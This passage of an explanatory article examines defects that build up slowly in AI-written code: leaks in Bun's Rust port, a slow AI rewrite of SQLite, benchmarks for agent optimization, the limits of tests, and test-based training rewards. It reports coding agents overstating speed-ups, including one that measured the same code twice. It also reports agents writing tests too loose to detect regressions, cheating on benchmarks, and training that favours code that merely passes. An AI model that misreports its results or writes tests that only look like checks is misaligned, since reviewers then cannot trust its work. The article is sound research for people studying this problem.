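The results do not separate the effect of Rust from the effect of a better search for leaks. The Bun team also improved its use of LeakSanitizer, a tool that detects leaked memory, so that it tracked every allocation in Bun's compiled code. Sumner presents the build leak as an example of what the team fixed after that. He credits Rust's automatic cleanup more directly with ending several leaks of file paths in error-handling code. Rust probably helped with the build leak too, since the team had tried a similar cleanup in Zig but did not merge it because they weren't confident enough that it was correct.

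### New bugs and continuous fuzzing

By July 8, when Sumner published his account, the new version had fixed 128 bugs reproducible in the last Zig version, ranging from leaks and crashes to help text in the wrong color. The port had also introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed.

The old version had been in use for years, while the port was less than two months old and available only as a preview release. Faults that take months to appear would not yet be among the 19, so those two numbers do not give a net improvement of 109 bugs.

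One regression appeared only at scale. Bun stores long file names in a global list made up of blocks. The Zig version gave each block room for 2,048 names, but the port used 64, with a comment describing the number as a "stand-in" for a later phase. This lowered the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded the new limit. The code had passed the tests and the AI review despite the comment.

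Another regression appeared only in release builds, because the port had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from them. Automatic reloading of edited pages worked in debug builds but broke in some cases for users.

Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June 17, about three weeks before Sumner's post. He reports that it started 10% faster on Linux but that few people otherwise noticed the change. Startup time doesn't measure whether a program degrades over long runtimes. A report from Prisma is more relevant. The database company had run into memory leaks with the old version, tested the Rust version against the same failures, and found that it handled them.

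The team was already fuzzing Bun's other functions around the clock before the port, and afterward it began doing the same for the parsers, the code that reads each file format. When the fuzzer finds a bug, it sends the case to Claude, which reproduces the problem and submits a pull request with a fix for a person to review.

By July, fuzzing had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests, which people could review far more easily than a million lines of code. But a parser reads one input and finishes, so this fuzzing is best at finding a single input that makes Bun fail. It would probably have missed the build leak, which became a problem only after hundreds of ordinary, successful builds.

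## Correct but slow: performance regressions in AI-written code

The damage from the leak in Bun's bundler accumulated over hundreds of builds, but defects that depend on scale can make a program slow from its first request, even when all its outputs are correct.

A language model's Rust rewrite of SQLite, a widely used database engine written in C, is an extreme example. The rewrite compiled, passed all its tests, and read and wrote SQLite's files correctly, according to gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026). But when a programmer who posts as @KatanaLarp compared the two in early 2026, the rewrite took 20,171 times as long to look up rows by primary key, the column that uniquely identifies each row. For 100 lookups in a table of 100 rows, SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the rewrite took 1,815 milliseconds.

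SQLite keeps a table's rows in a tree sorted by an internal row number. If a table has an integer primary key, SQLite treats that column as another name for the row number, so it can follow the tree straight to the right row. The rewrite also had a working tree search, but used it only when a query referred to the row number by one of SQLite's built-in names, such as "rowid". When a query used the column's own name, such as "id", the rewrite read every row in the table. Both methods return the same answer, so a test that checks only the answer won't detect the slower one.

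The gap between the two methods widens as the table grows. If each step down the tree halves the rows left to search, a lookup in a table of n rows takes about log₂ n steps, while a full scan takes n.

| Rows in the table | Steps in a tree search | Rows read in a full scan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 10,000 | 714 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

At 100 rows, the scan accounts for only a 14-fold slowdown. The remaining factor of about 1,400 must come from other overhead in the rewrite. In larger tables, the scan would account for most of the slowdown. If the rewrite spent all of its 1,815 milliseconds reading rows, it took 0.18 milliseconds per row, and a single lookup among a million rows would take three minutes. This is an upper estimate, since some of the time was probably fixed overhead for each query. A unit test that looked up one row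 in a table of five would have finished in under 20 milliseconds.

### Regressions in code from older models

One bad database is little evidence of how often AI models write slow code. In *Performance analysis of AI-generated code*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this on short programming exercises. They tested GitHub Copilot's code completion, Copilot Chat running GPT-4.1, and two small models of about 7 billion parameters each (CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder). All four are much less capable than the models programmers use now.

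The researchers kept only programs that passed their tests. They ran each Python program and a reference solution 11 times, discarded the first run, and compared the other ten. They counted a regression if the program was slower than the reference and the difference was statistically significant with at least a medium effect size, which here measures how consistently one program's runs are slower than the other's. The table gives the share of correct programs with regressions.

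| Exercises | Copilot | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28% | 13% | 32% | 33% |
| MBPP | 17% | 16% | 14% | 47% |
| EvalPerf | 72% | 74% | 77% | 75% |

HumanEval and MBPP are general sets of small problems. EvalPerf uses inputs that take a lot of computation, so inefficient code is more likely to run noticeably slower than efficient code. Its standard is also harder, because Li and colleagues compared each program with the most efficient of several reference solutions.

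Copilot Chat passed the most tests on HumanEval and EvalPerf but had the most slow programs on HumanEval and MBPP. On MBPP, a static analysis tool flagged 66 possible performance problems in Copilot Chat's code and 274 in Copilot's, but Copilot Chat produced almost three times as many programs that actually ran slower as Copilot did.

Many of these slowdowns would not matter in practice, because the exercises are tiny and the statistical test does not account for how many seconds a program loses. In one regression, the whole check took 68 microseconds. The causes are more informative, because some would produce serious slowdowns with larger inputs. Li and colleagues sorted the causes into four groups.

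| Cause | Example | Faster alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient function calls | Generating a random decimal and converting it to an integer | Asking for a random integer |
| Inefficient looping | Adding to a string inside a loop, which can copy the whole string each time | Joining the pieces once at the end |
| Inefficient algorithms | Finding a greatest common divisor by repeated subtraction | Using remainders |
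| Poor use of language features | Calculating the magnitude of a complex number by hand | Calling the built-in function |

On MBPP, function calls were the most common cause for three of the four tools. For Copilot it was inefficient algorithms.

The code in the random-number example wastes about the same small amount of time on every call, but an inefficient algorithm can waste much more. Asked to find the prime factors of a number, all four tools wrote code that may try every divisor up to the number itself, while the human solution stops at the square root. Nobody would notice the difference with a number like 70, but for a prime close to a billion, the AI versions would try about a billion divisors and the human version about 31,600. At ten million divisors a second, the AI versions would take 100 seconds and the human version 3 milliseconds.

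Showing the models examples of these mistakes made their code faster in most cases. Asking them to reason step by step did not help consistently, and sometimes made the code slower.

### Slower than which human code?

The reference solutions in these exercises are better than typical human code, because experienced programmers wrote them or researchers selected them for speed. AI-written code can look slow or fast depending on what it is compared with. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier results from LeetCode, a website of programming problems. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's solutions took 3.12 times as long as the reference solutions, while Coignion and colleagues (2024) found that language models' solutions ran faster than most human submissions. Both can be true if the typical submission is much slower than the reference.

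The speed of AI-written code also depends on whether the prompt asks for speed. In the AlgoTune benchmark, a model gets a working reference function and has to write a faster one with the same outputs, timing its attempts as it goes. GPT-5.2 scored 2.05x and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.02x, where a score above 1 means faster than the reference. So some of the inefficiency in AI-written code is probably due to prompts that ask only for correct output, rather than to limits on what the models can do.

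The most direct comparison for everyday work comes from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the result. In 2025 it examined 470 open-source pull requests, 320 partly AI-written and 150 apparently written by humans. It reported that excessive input and output, such as reading the same file repeatedly, was about eight times as common in the AI group. However, it found few performance problems of any kind, so the ratio is based on small numbers. The two groups of pull requests may also have involved different kinds of work.

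Human programmers often slow software down. Chen and Shang (2017) studied code changes that predate AI coding tools and found at least one significant performance regression in 19.6% of those to Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, and in 67.4% of those to RxJava, a Java library.

The evidence shows only that older models, when not asked for speed, often wrote slower code than a good programmer would. None of these studies shows that today's models write slower code than an ordinary programmer given the same task and amount of time.

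### How benchmarks score a speed-up

Exercises of a few lines also leave out the hardest part of the job, finding the slow code in a large program. Three benchmarks test this by giving an agent code from real projects as it was before an expert made it faster.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks from 10 codebases. In each task, the agent gets the code and a test script that runs too slowly. It can edit the project, run it and time it, but its instructions, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, prohibit tailoring changes to the inputs in that script. SWE-Perf has 140 tasks from nine Python projects. SWE-fficiency has 498, also from nine Python projects, including the widely used libraries numpy and pandas.

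All three require the program to keep working correctly, but they score speed differently. Suppose a job originally takes 10 seconds, the expert's version takes 2, and the agent's takes 4. The expert's version is 5 times as fast as the original, and the agent's is 2.5 times as fast.

| Benchmark | How it scores speed | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | Pass if the agent gets at least 95% of the expert's speed-up | Fail |
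| SWE-fficiency | Agent's speed-up divided by the expert's | 0.5 |
| SWE-Perf | Percentage cut in running time, allowing for noise | Up to 60% |

To pass on GSO, the agent would have to cut the job's runtime to about 2.1 seconds, so an agent can make many useful improvements and still score low. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit, but an agent that changed nothing would still score 0.2 in this example, because its speed-up would be 1.

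Scores on GSO have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, late that year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* lists a top score of 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 42.4% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. Newer models have since come out. GSO also publishes scores that penalize cheating, such as storing answers in advance, but Stanford AIMS Lab does not specify whether its figures include that adjustment.

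The agents tested in the SWE-fficiency paper achieved less than 0.23 of the expert's speed-up. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed only one model for SWE-fficiency, MiniMax M3, with a score of 0.348, so that figure is a poor guide to what the best models can do.

These comparisons disadvantage the agents in one respect, because the benchmarks include only cases where an expert found a worthwhile improvement and leave out those where experts looked and found nothing. But the agents also get help that a programmer might not have had, since the test script shows which operation is slow.

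### Slow systems made of many services

Large web applications often consist of many microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network. The way these services interact can make a request slow even if each service looks efficient on its own. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find such problems.

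The researchers searched more than 10,000 changes to open-source microservice projects for real examples, but found only 15 that were purely performance fixes and involved more than one service or shared data. So they took seven working applications, removed existing inefficiencies, and added new ones, such as splitting one service into four that had to call one another in turn. This produced 65 tasks. An agent had two hours for each task and could run a script that simulated users' requests.

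The score is the percentage of the added delay that the agent removes. If L_D is the average response time of the slowed system, L_R that of the original and L_O that of the agent's version, the score is

100 × (L_D − L_O) / (L_D − L_R),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. The agent in the earlier example, which cut 10 seconds to 4 when 2 was possible, would score 75. A version that fails a functional test scores 0, as does one that gains speed by removing a safeguard such as a security check.

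Zhang and colleagues tested three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), each with three agent programs, and ran every combination three times on every task. The best combination averaged 42.0. Across all 1,755 runs, agents fully restored the original speed in 16.7% and removed part of the delay in another 27.4%. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not tested and might do better.

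Of the 982 runs that scored zero, almost half produced a working system that obeyed the rules but was no faster. In one of them, the main fault was a single lock around five cache reads, and contention for it made the system 141 times slower under load. The agent correctly combined seven network calls into one. It also looked at the code with the lock but left it unchanged because the five reads were "cheap". Each read was fast, but requests had to queue for the lock, and the average response time stayed at almost 6 seconds.

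A measurement under load would have revealed the queue, but reading the code did not. When the researchers gave one combination a tool for measuring where requests spent their time, its average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7. Although they ran that version only once, the improvement is probably real, because the averages of single runs without the tool had ranged from 37.9 to 40.2. Scores fell on two of the seven applications.

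### Do agents' performance fixes work?

Agents now propose speed improvements to real projects without a benchmark to grade them. Qi and colleagues collected such proposals and reran some to check whether they worked.

The researchers began with 71,677 pull requests that six coding agents had opened by October 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. A text filter picked out 7,660 that seemed to describe a performance fix. Two language models then judged whether each one's main purpose was to make the product more efficient, and a third settled disagreements. This left 1,613. Three of the researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,262, from 582 projects. They estimate that the text filter missed about a tenth of the real fixes.

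Only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Project maintainers merged 57% of the fixes on which they had reached a decision, and fixes with a performance test fared no better than the rest. (Reviewers asked for a measurement in just 3% of the rejections.)

Even a performance test may be too loose to detect the problem. Copilot sped up a function in a build tool called rsbuild and added a test requiring it to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code already did so in 0.041 milliseconds, so the test would pass even if someone restored it. The agent Devin reportedly cut an operation in the scheduling software Cal.com from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and the fix came with a test that allowed 2 seconds. That test would fail if someone restored the old code, but it would still pass if a later change made the new code 28 times slower.

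Qi and colleagues reran rejected and merged fixes separately. They sampled 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions included a measurement, and got 23 to run. An AI agent timed the old and new code three times each. They counted a claim as confirmed if the fix achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, so a fix said to triple the speed had to at least double it.

Six of the 23 claims held, four held partly, and 13 failed. In six of the failures, the change made the code slower. One change made a database query on 1,000 rows take 80 times as long. Another added a cache to an extension for the 3D graphics program Blender and made its benchmark 57 times slower. In its before-and-after comparison, the agent had measured the same version of the code twice.

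This was a small pilot, and the AI agent had to devise its own workload for 16 of the 23 fixes. Some of those workloads may not have included the situation in which the fix would have helped.

The researchers tested the merged fixes more carefully. They chose 30 that changed a test file and that they could build and run in isolation, then timed each at three workload sizes, with 12 runs per version at each size. A fix counted as successful only if, at the largest size, it produced a statistically clear reduction of at least 5% in running time and matched any figure claimed for it.

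| Result | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Helped, but less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain | 6 |
| Slower | 3 |

The two groups differed in how the researchers selected them, how many times they ran them and what counted as success, so comparing 18 of 30 with 6 of 23 does not show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones.

Five of the 18 successful fixes helped only with larger workloads. In a Java library, an agent replaced a linear search over keys with a binary search. The new version was 9% slower with the four keys in the agent's own test but 4.8 times as fast with 600. A reviewer who benchmarked only one small input would have rejected a useful change.

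That change also introduced a bug that the project later had to fix. The binary search could miss a key if a program inserted keys in descending order. Qi and colleagues generated extra tests for every changed line and found that 14 of the 30 merged fixes altered the program's behavior in ways not mentioned in their descriptions. One fix to a statistics library used a faster formula whose relative error could reach 13% when the numbers were far from zero. In another project, a service that limits how often each client can send requests began letting blocked clients through once more than 1,024 clients were active, presumably because it had lost its records of some clients.

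The agents' own tests caught none of this. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests could run on the old code, they also passed on it, so they could not show that the fix had any effect. Only two of the 30 fixes came with tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

Qi and colleagues didn't rerun any human fixes, so their results can't show whether agents are worse at this than people. Human optimizations can also make code slower. Selakovic and Pradel (2016) found that 16% of 98 JavaScript optimizations did so in at least one JavaScript engine. The agents' fixes also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may check their work more carefully.

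About one in nine of the problems that agents set out to fix were in a category made up mostly of leaks and unbounded resources, so agents do repair some defects that build up over time. They may also add new ones. Caching results was the most common remedy in the whole collection, used in 20% of the fixes, and it creates unbounded state if nothing limits the cache. A timing benchmark that lasts a few seconds would record the gain in speed but miss this buildup.

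## Why a passing test suite says little about long runs

To catch a slow defect, a test has to run the faulty code often enough for the damage to show and measure the resource that the defect uses up. Its test oracle, the rule that decides whether a behavior passes or fails, also has to count the change in that resource as a failure. Ordinary test suites often meet none of these conditions.

The web service that leaks 1 KB per request would leak only 200 KB during a test suite that sends 200 requests, which is one twenty-thousandth of its 4 GB of memory. Running the suite 20,000 times wouldn't help, because each run normally starts a new process with fresh memory, so no process would leak more than 200 KB. Many suites also clean up between tests, for example by emptying the database, so that one test can't affect the next. This makes ordinary bugs easier to trace, but it removes the leftover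 state that would reveal a slow defect.

Small inputs also hide defects that depend on scale, and tests may not run some code at all. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covers 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents, identifies error-handling code as a weak spot in test coverage in both Java and Python. Several of the leaks in Claude Code, Bun and the AI-written image converter happened only after an error or an interruption, so a test suite with this gap might never run the faulty lines.

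Suppose a test sends the leaking service a million requests in one process. The service leaks 1 GB, but every response is correct, so the test will pass if it checks only the responses. If it also records memory use, it will still pass unless someone has set a limit. A very loose limit is little better than none. The rsbuild speed test, for example, allowed over 2,000 times as long as the old code took.

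Tests of caches often miss problems that appear only over long runs. In one fix that Qi and colleagues examined, Copilot added a cache for users' names and email addresses to the program GitButler. One test looked up the same name twice and checked that only the first lookup reached a simulated version of the underlying service. That test would pass even if the cache kept every entry forever.

### Why a memory limit needs a number

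A resource budget is a stated limit on memory, time or another resource that a program must not exceed. Without one, a test may have nothing to check. Let M(t) be a program's memory use at time t, and compare two claims:

- Memory stays under 4 GB: M(t) < 4 GB for every t.
- Memory stays bounded by some limit: there is a number L such that M(t) < L for every t.

A single reading of 4.1 GB refutes the claim that a program's memory use never exceeds 4 GB. No finite run can refute or confirm the claim that memory use stays below some unspecified limit. If the highest reading so far is 90 GB, the limit might be 91 GB, and even if memory use stays flat during the test, it could start climbing an hour after the test ends.

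A finite run can't confirm that a program has no unbounded state. Someone has to replace that claim with a numeric limit, such as "under 4 GB for 30 days at 50 requests a second", which a test can settle, at least for that run. Bounded state isn't quite what an operator needs anyway, since a cache that levels off at 6 GB is bounded but will still crash a server with 4 GB.

A test's limit on memory growth determines how long the test has to run. If a program leaks r bytes per request and the limit is B bytes, the test needs B / r requests to reach it. At 50 requests a second, a leak of 1 KB per request takes 22 hours to reach a limit of 4 GB but only 200 seconds to reach one of 10 MB.

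A tight limit on memory growth can fail a healthy program, though. The Rust version of Bun gained 60 MB between its 500th and 1,000th builds before leveling off, so a test that allowed 50 MB of growth over those builds would have rejected it. Whoever sets the limit has to know roughly how the program behaves when nothing is wrong.

One way around this is to take the number from another program. The benchmark in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) includes a separate set of tests for resource use. While they run, it samples the memory and processor use of the test process and any processes it starts, then compares the averages with those of a reference program. This meets the second condition and partly meets the third, because it gives a score rather than a pass or a failure. But the measurement lasts only as long as the tests do.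 Unless the tests send a great many requests, a program that leaks 1 KB per request will score about the same as one that leaks nothing.

### What 48 hours without a failure can support

Some failures happen more or less at random, such as a crash that needs a rare combination of inputs. For these, a long run without a failure supports a claim about future reliability, but a weaker one than most people would guess.

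Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a simple model. A program receives K inputs an hour, and each has the same small probability p of causing a failure. The chance of getting through T hours without one is

(1 − p)^(KT) ≈ e^(−λT),

where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

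e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

If a program runs for T hours without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence, because at a higher rate fewer than 5% of such runs would be free of failures. A 48-hour run without a failure therefore supports a mean time between failures of only about 16 hours. Supporting a claim of 30 days would take 90 days without a failure.

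Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approach the question from the other side and calculate the chance that a program will keep working. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program with t₀ clean hours behind it will last another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 48 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 48 and a 6% chance of lasting another 30 days. These odds assume that every failure rate was equally likely at the start. On that assumption, the chance that the rate exceeds 3/T, where T is the failure-free running time, is 5%, which matches the usual 95% confidence bound. Other evidence, such as a good record with similar software, can raise the odds, but it has to be very strong. In one published example, a tester who needs a median time to failure of a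 million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before starting.

Finding and fixing faults during testing gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed test data from a command and control system. The total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

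Both papers are about software whose failure could kill people, and they set extremely high reliability targets. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. One copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Most web services need nothing like that. If the failure rate is constant, 90 machines running for one day provide as much evidence as one machine running for 90 days, so a company could support a 30-day claim in a day by renting servers. The test inputs would have to resemble real use, which Littlewood and Strigini say is not always easy to achieve. But for ordinary software, the statistics of random failures are not a serious obstacle.

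### Why a leak breaks the calculation

Testing on more machines can't replace testing for longer when the failure rate depends on how long each machine has been running. Suppose the leaking service receives 10 requests a second instead of 50. It leaks 36 MB an hour and fills its 4 GB after about 111 hours. The leak has almost no chance of causing a failure before then, when failure becomes practically certain.

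Running this service on 100 machines for 48 hours would give 4,800 hours without a failure. The 3/T rule would then support a mean time between failures of 1,600 hours, but every machine would fail at about hour 111. Similarly, 100 Boeing 787s kept powered on for 200 days would log a total of 20,000 days without the counter overflowing, and then all of them could lose power on day 248.

With a single machine, the rule errs in the other direction, supporting only 16 hours when the service will reliably run for 111. For a defect that depends on running time, the longest time any one process ran matters far more than the total hours tested. Ten thousand one-minute test runs add up to almost a week, but they show only how the program behaves in its first minute.

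Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the probability of failure changes during a mission, the tester has to estimate it separately for each point in time, with the system in a state it could be in at that point. This takes even more testing than estimating a constant probability does.

That is true if the tester only watches for failures, which is how both papers treat testing. But a leak is easier to catch than a random crash in one respect, because it leaves evidence long before anything fails. The service in this example would leak about 1.7 GB in 48 hours. A tester who recorded its memory use could see the trend on the first day and estimate when the memory would run out, though a cache that would later level off might look the same. A counter also leaves evidence, but only if the tester thinks to record its value.

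### Which slow defects are cheap to test

Writing better tests works very well for many of the slow defects that ordinary tests miss, and the better tests take seconds or minutes to run.

| Defect | A cheap test |
|---|---|
| Leak on every request | Send 10,000 requests to one process and limit the growth in memory |
| Files left behind after errors | Cause 1,000 errors and count the files |
| Counter overflow | Start the counter just below its largest value |
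| Rounding drift | Set the clock to 100 hours and compare the result with an exact calculation |
| Slow algorithm | Double the data and limit the increase in running time |

If the 787's counter did count hundredths of a second, starting it 1,000 counts below its limit would have exposed the overflow in 10 seconds. The hard part was suspecting that counter. The Patriot's programmers could have set the clock to 100 hours and checked the range gate in one short test, but the Army did not expect anyone to run the system that long.

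Other defects stay expensive even after someone has thought of them:

- **Growth that depends on elapsed time.** Sending requests faster does not speed it up. The leak in the plain language model server that Cotroneo and Cukic tested may be of this kind.
- **Fragmented memory.** Free memory can end up scattered in pieces too small to use. How fast this happens depends on the order in which the program allocates and frees blocks of different sizes, so repeating one request 10,000 times may not reproduce it.
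- **Growth in rare jumps.** A short test can fall between two jumps, as it could have with one of the engines in the same study.
- **Growth that depends on what users do.** A load test that repeats a limited set of values, like the one for the AI-written credit card services, may not reproduce it.

A test can expose a leak with an unusual trigger once a programmer suspects what the trigger is. For example, if a programmer suspects that Claude Code leaks when a server reconnects, a test can repeat the reconnection a thousand times. But a large program has many such events, and some leaks may occur only when two or more of them happen in a particular order. Bun has many leak tests, but they missed the leak in its bundler.

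A team could also catch many leaks that nobody had thought of by running every existing test a thousand times in one process and failing the run if memory grows past a set limit. This would still miss leaks in code that the tests don't reach, and some tests, such as one that creates a user with a fixed name, can't run twice without a reset.

### How often tests check resources

Programmers rarely write even short performance tests. *Unit Testing Performance in Java Projects* (2017) noted that tools for testing the performance of small units of code had existed for over a decade, but that such tests seemed much less common than tests of functionality. *Automated Identification of Performance Changes at Code Level* (2023) cites an earlier finding that fewer than 0.4% of open-source projects maintain performance benchmarks. The share with performance tests was higher, at 9% (28 projects), among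 the Python deep-learning projects in *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024). These figures cover all kinds of performance tests, most of which measure speed over a few seconds, so tests for gradual memory growth are presumably even rarer.

Developers may put little work into performance tests, even in projects that have them. Qi and colleagues cite a survey by Leitner and Bezemer (2017) of 111 Java projects with such tests. In 48% of them, one developer had written every performance test, and only 16% used a benchmarking framework. Running time is probably part of the reason, since few teams would wait for a slow suite before every merge if they couldn't trust the results. Laaber and Leitner (2018) found that the performance suites of ten Java and Go projects took between 11 minutes and nearly nine hours to run, and that some results varied by 50% or more between runs.

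Coding agents now write many of the tests. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that agents' pull requests have become more likely to include tests over time. However, the tests mostly check outputs. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined the test files that five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote while fixing 500 reported problems in Python projects. The files contained 8,796 assertions, which are statements that make a test fail if a condition is false.

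Depending on the model, between 51.5% and 59.7% of the assertions required an exact value. Only 3.5% to 9.2% accepted a range or an approximate value, or checked for an expected error. A check such as "memory grew by less than 10 MB" would belong to this small group, so few of the assertions can have been resource budgets of that form. (A resource check can also require an exact value, for example that the number of open files returns to where it started.)

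The same files contained about five times as many print statements as assertions. An agent can learn from a printed value while it works, but printing cannot make a test fail, so it doesn't protect the program against later changes. Most of the reported problems probably had nothing to do with memory or speed, and an agent fixing a wrong output has little reason to measure either.

Performance fixes are a fairer test because their whole purpose is to save time or memory. Qi and colleagues found that agents changed a test in 37% of these fixes, compared with 15% in an earlier collection of 570 human fixes from other projects. But of the 140 fixes that came with a performance test or benchmark, 49 used a toy workload, and only 91 had one that ran in the project's automatic checks.

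Agents do not seem to write much weaker tests than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that agents used somewhat more weak assertions than people, but the gap was smaller than expected. In that study, a strong assertion checks for a specific output, a change of state or some other nontrivial behavior. A suite could therefore consist entirely of strong assertions and never measure memory.

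Writing more tests does not fix this. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many tests as the human baseline, but each covered only 2.2 lines of the program, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test. Codex's tests covered more than the human-written ones, at 11.6 lines each.

That study also counted vacuous tests, which still pass after someone replaces the function they cover with an empty stand-in. Claude Code had the highest rate on average, and the rate rose from Python to C++ to Rust. To check whether a suite can detect a leak, a reviewer could similarly add a line that keeps 1 KB of memory on every call and see whether any test fails.

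## What test-based reward selects for

A defect that tests miss can also escape correction when developers train a model with a test-based reward. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, describe the standard recipe for code, which repeats four steps:

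1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. A separate system runs each program on tests that the model can't see.
3. A program that passes every test earns a reward, such as 1, and any other program earns 0.
4. Training adjusts the model so that programs with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

A common algorithm for the last step is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each program with the others in its group. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, give the formula for a program's "advantage", which sets how hard training pushes its probability up or down:

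advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

### Three leaky programs and a clean one

Suppose a model writes eight versions of the web service from the opening example. Four fail the tests, three pass but leak 1 KB per request, and one passes without leaking. The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each failing program gets an advantage of −1, and each passing program gets

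(1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1.

The clean program gets exactly the same push as the leaky ones, so this reward can't teach the model to prefer it.

Training would still change how much leaky code the model writes. If it eliminated the programs that fail the tests and kept the three-to-one ratio of leaky to clean programs among those that pass, the leaky share of the model's output would rise from 37.5% to 75% and the clean share from 12.5% to 25%.

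The three-to-one ratio of leaky to clean programs might grow. In the simplest version of the update, the model has one adjustable score for each kind of program, and each score rises on average in proportion to that kind's probability times its advantage. This product is 0.375 for leaky programs and 0.125 for clean ones, so leaky programs become even more common relative to clean ones, although both earn the same reward. In real models, training on one program also changes the probability of others, which could weaken or strengthen this effect.

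### Indifference or selection against cleanup?

In the example, leaks don't affect the reward. But the reward would select against cleanup code if programs with it passed the tests less often. That is plausible, because cleanup can break a program, as it did when the port of Bun freed a connection's memory too early. A program that never frees memory can't fail this way, and a short test won't reveal its leaks.

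The closest evidence concerns slow algorithms rather than leaks. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a model on programming-contest problems with different rewards. The most lenient reward counted only tests with an input length under 100, and the strictest counted every test. They then ran every model's programs on full test suites. On hard problems, models trained with lenient rewards exceeded time or memory limits more often, while those trained with strict rewards gave more wrong answers. Both groups solved about the same number of problems.

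Test-based reward seems to favor slow programs rather than merely fail to penalize them. Efficient algorithms seem to be harder to get right, so when the tests are too small to penalize brute force, brute-force programs pass more often and training reinforces them. But the study compared rewards with one another, not models before and after training. The researchers also gave the slow programs 100 times as long to run and had a model judge those that still hit a limit. They reclassified 5% to 32% of the slow programs as incorrect, but the trade-off remained.

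In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, before and after training it on correctness alone. They used 306 tasks that each came with a simple, unoptimized solution. Before training, the model solved 34 tasks, and nine of its correct programs (26%) were no faster than the simple solution. After training, it solved 153, and 56 of those programs (37%) were no faster. The share of slow programs could have risen by chance, or because the newly solved tasks were harder to speed up.

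Whenever the tests don't measure memory, code that leaks gets the same reward as otherwise identical code that doesn't. It is reasonable to suspect that test-based reward actively selects against cleanup, but none of these experiments tested that.

### What other training might supply

Models also learn from human-written code, people's preferences between answers, and grades from other models. Any of these might favor clean code where tests do not.

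More skilled models write code that is better in some ways that tests don't measure. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared 13 models and found that those that solved more contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability and security issues (correlations of −0.96 and −0.97). Solving more problems was only weakly correlated with writing faster code (0.22 and 0.15 on two efficiency benchmarks). But when the task was to speed up a real project, scores on a general coding benchmark correlated strongly with performance (0.95 on GSO and 0.98 on SWE-fficiency), though a few much weaker models probably inflate these figures. Skill seems to help with speed mainly when someone asks for speed. Kadam did not measure reliability, so it is unclear whether leaks decline with skill, as security issues do, or persist, as slow code does.

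Human preferences probably help less. A person comparing two programs can judge their answers and style, but would mark down the leaky one only if they noticed the missing cleanup.

A model grader could look for the leak deliberately. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, point out that pass-or-fail rewards can't discourage bad habits that don't affect the chance of passing. They had a model score a coding agent's possible next steps against four human-written criteria, kept the best ones, and trained the agent on 500 of the resulting successful runs. It then fixed more bugs than an agent trained on runs selected by tests alone. The criteria covered how the agent worked, such as whether it avoided unproductive loops, but someone could add one requiring the program to close every file it opens. The grader would still have to spot the leak in the code, and model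 judgments of code can be poor. Kadam cites a study in which a model's readability scores for Python had a correlation of 0.02 with human ratings.

### Training models to write efficient code

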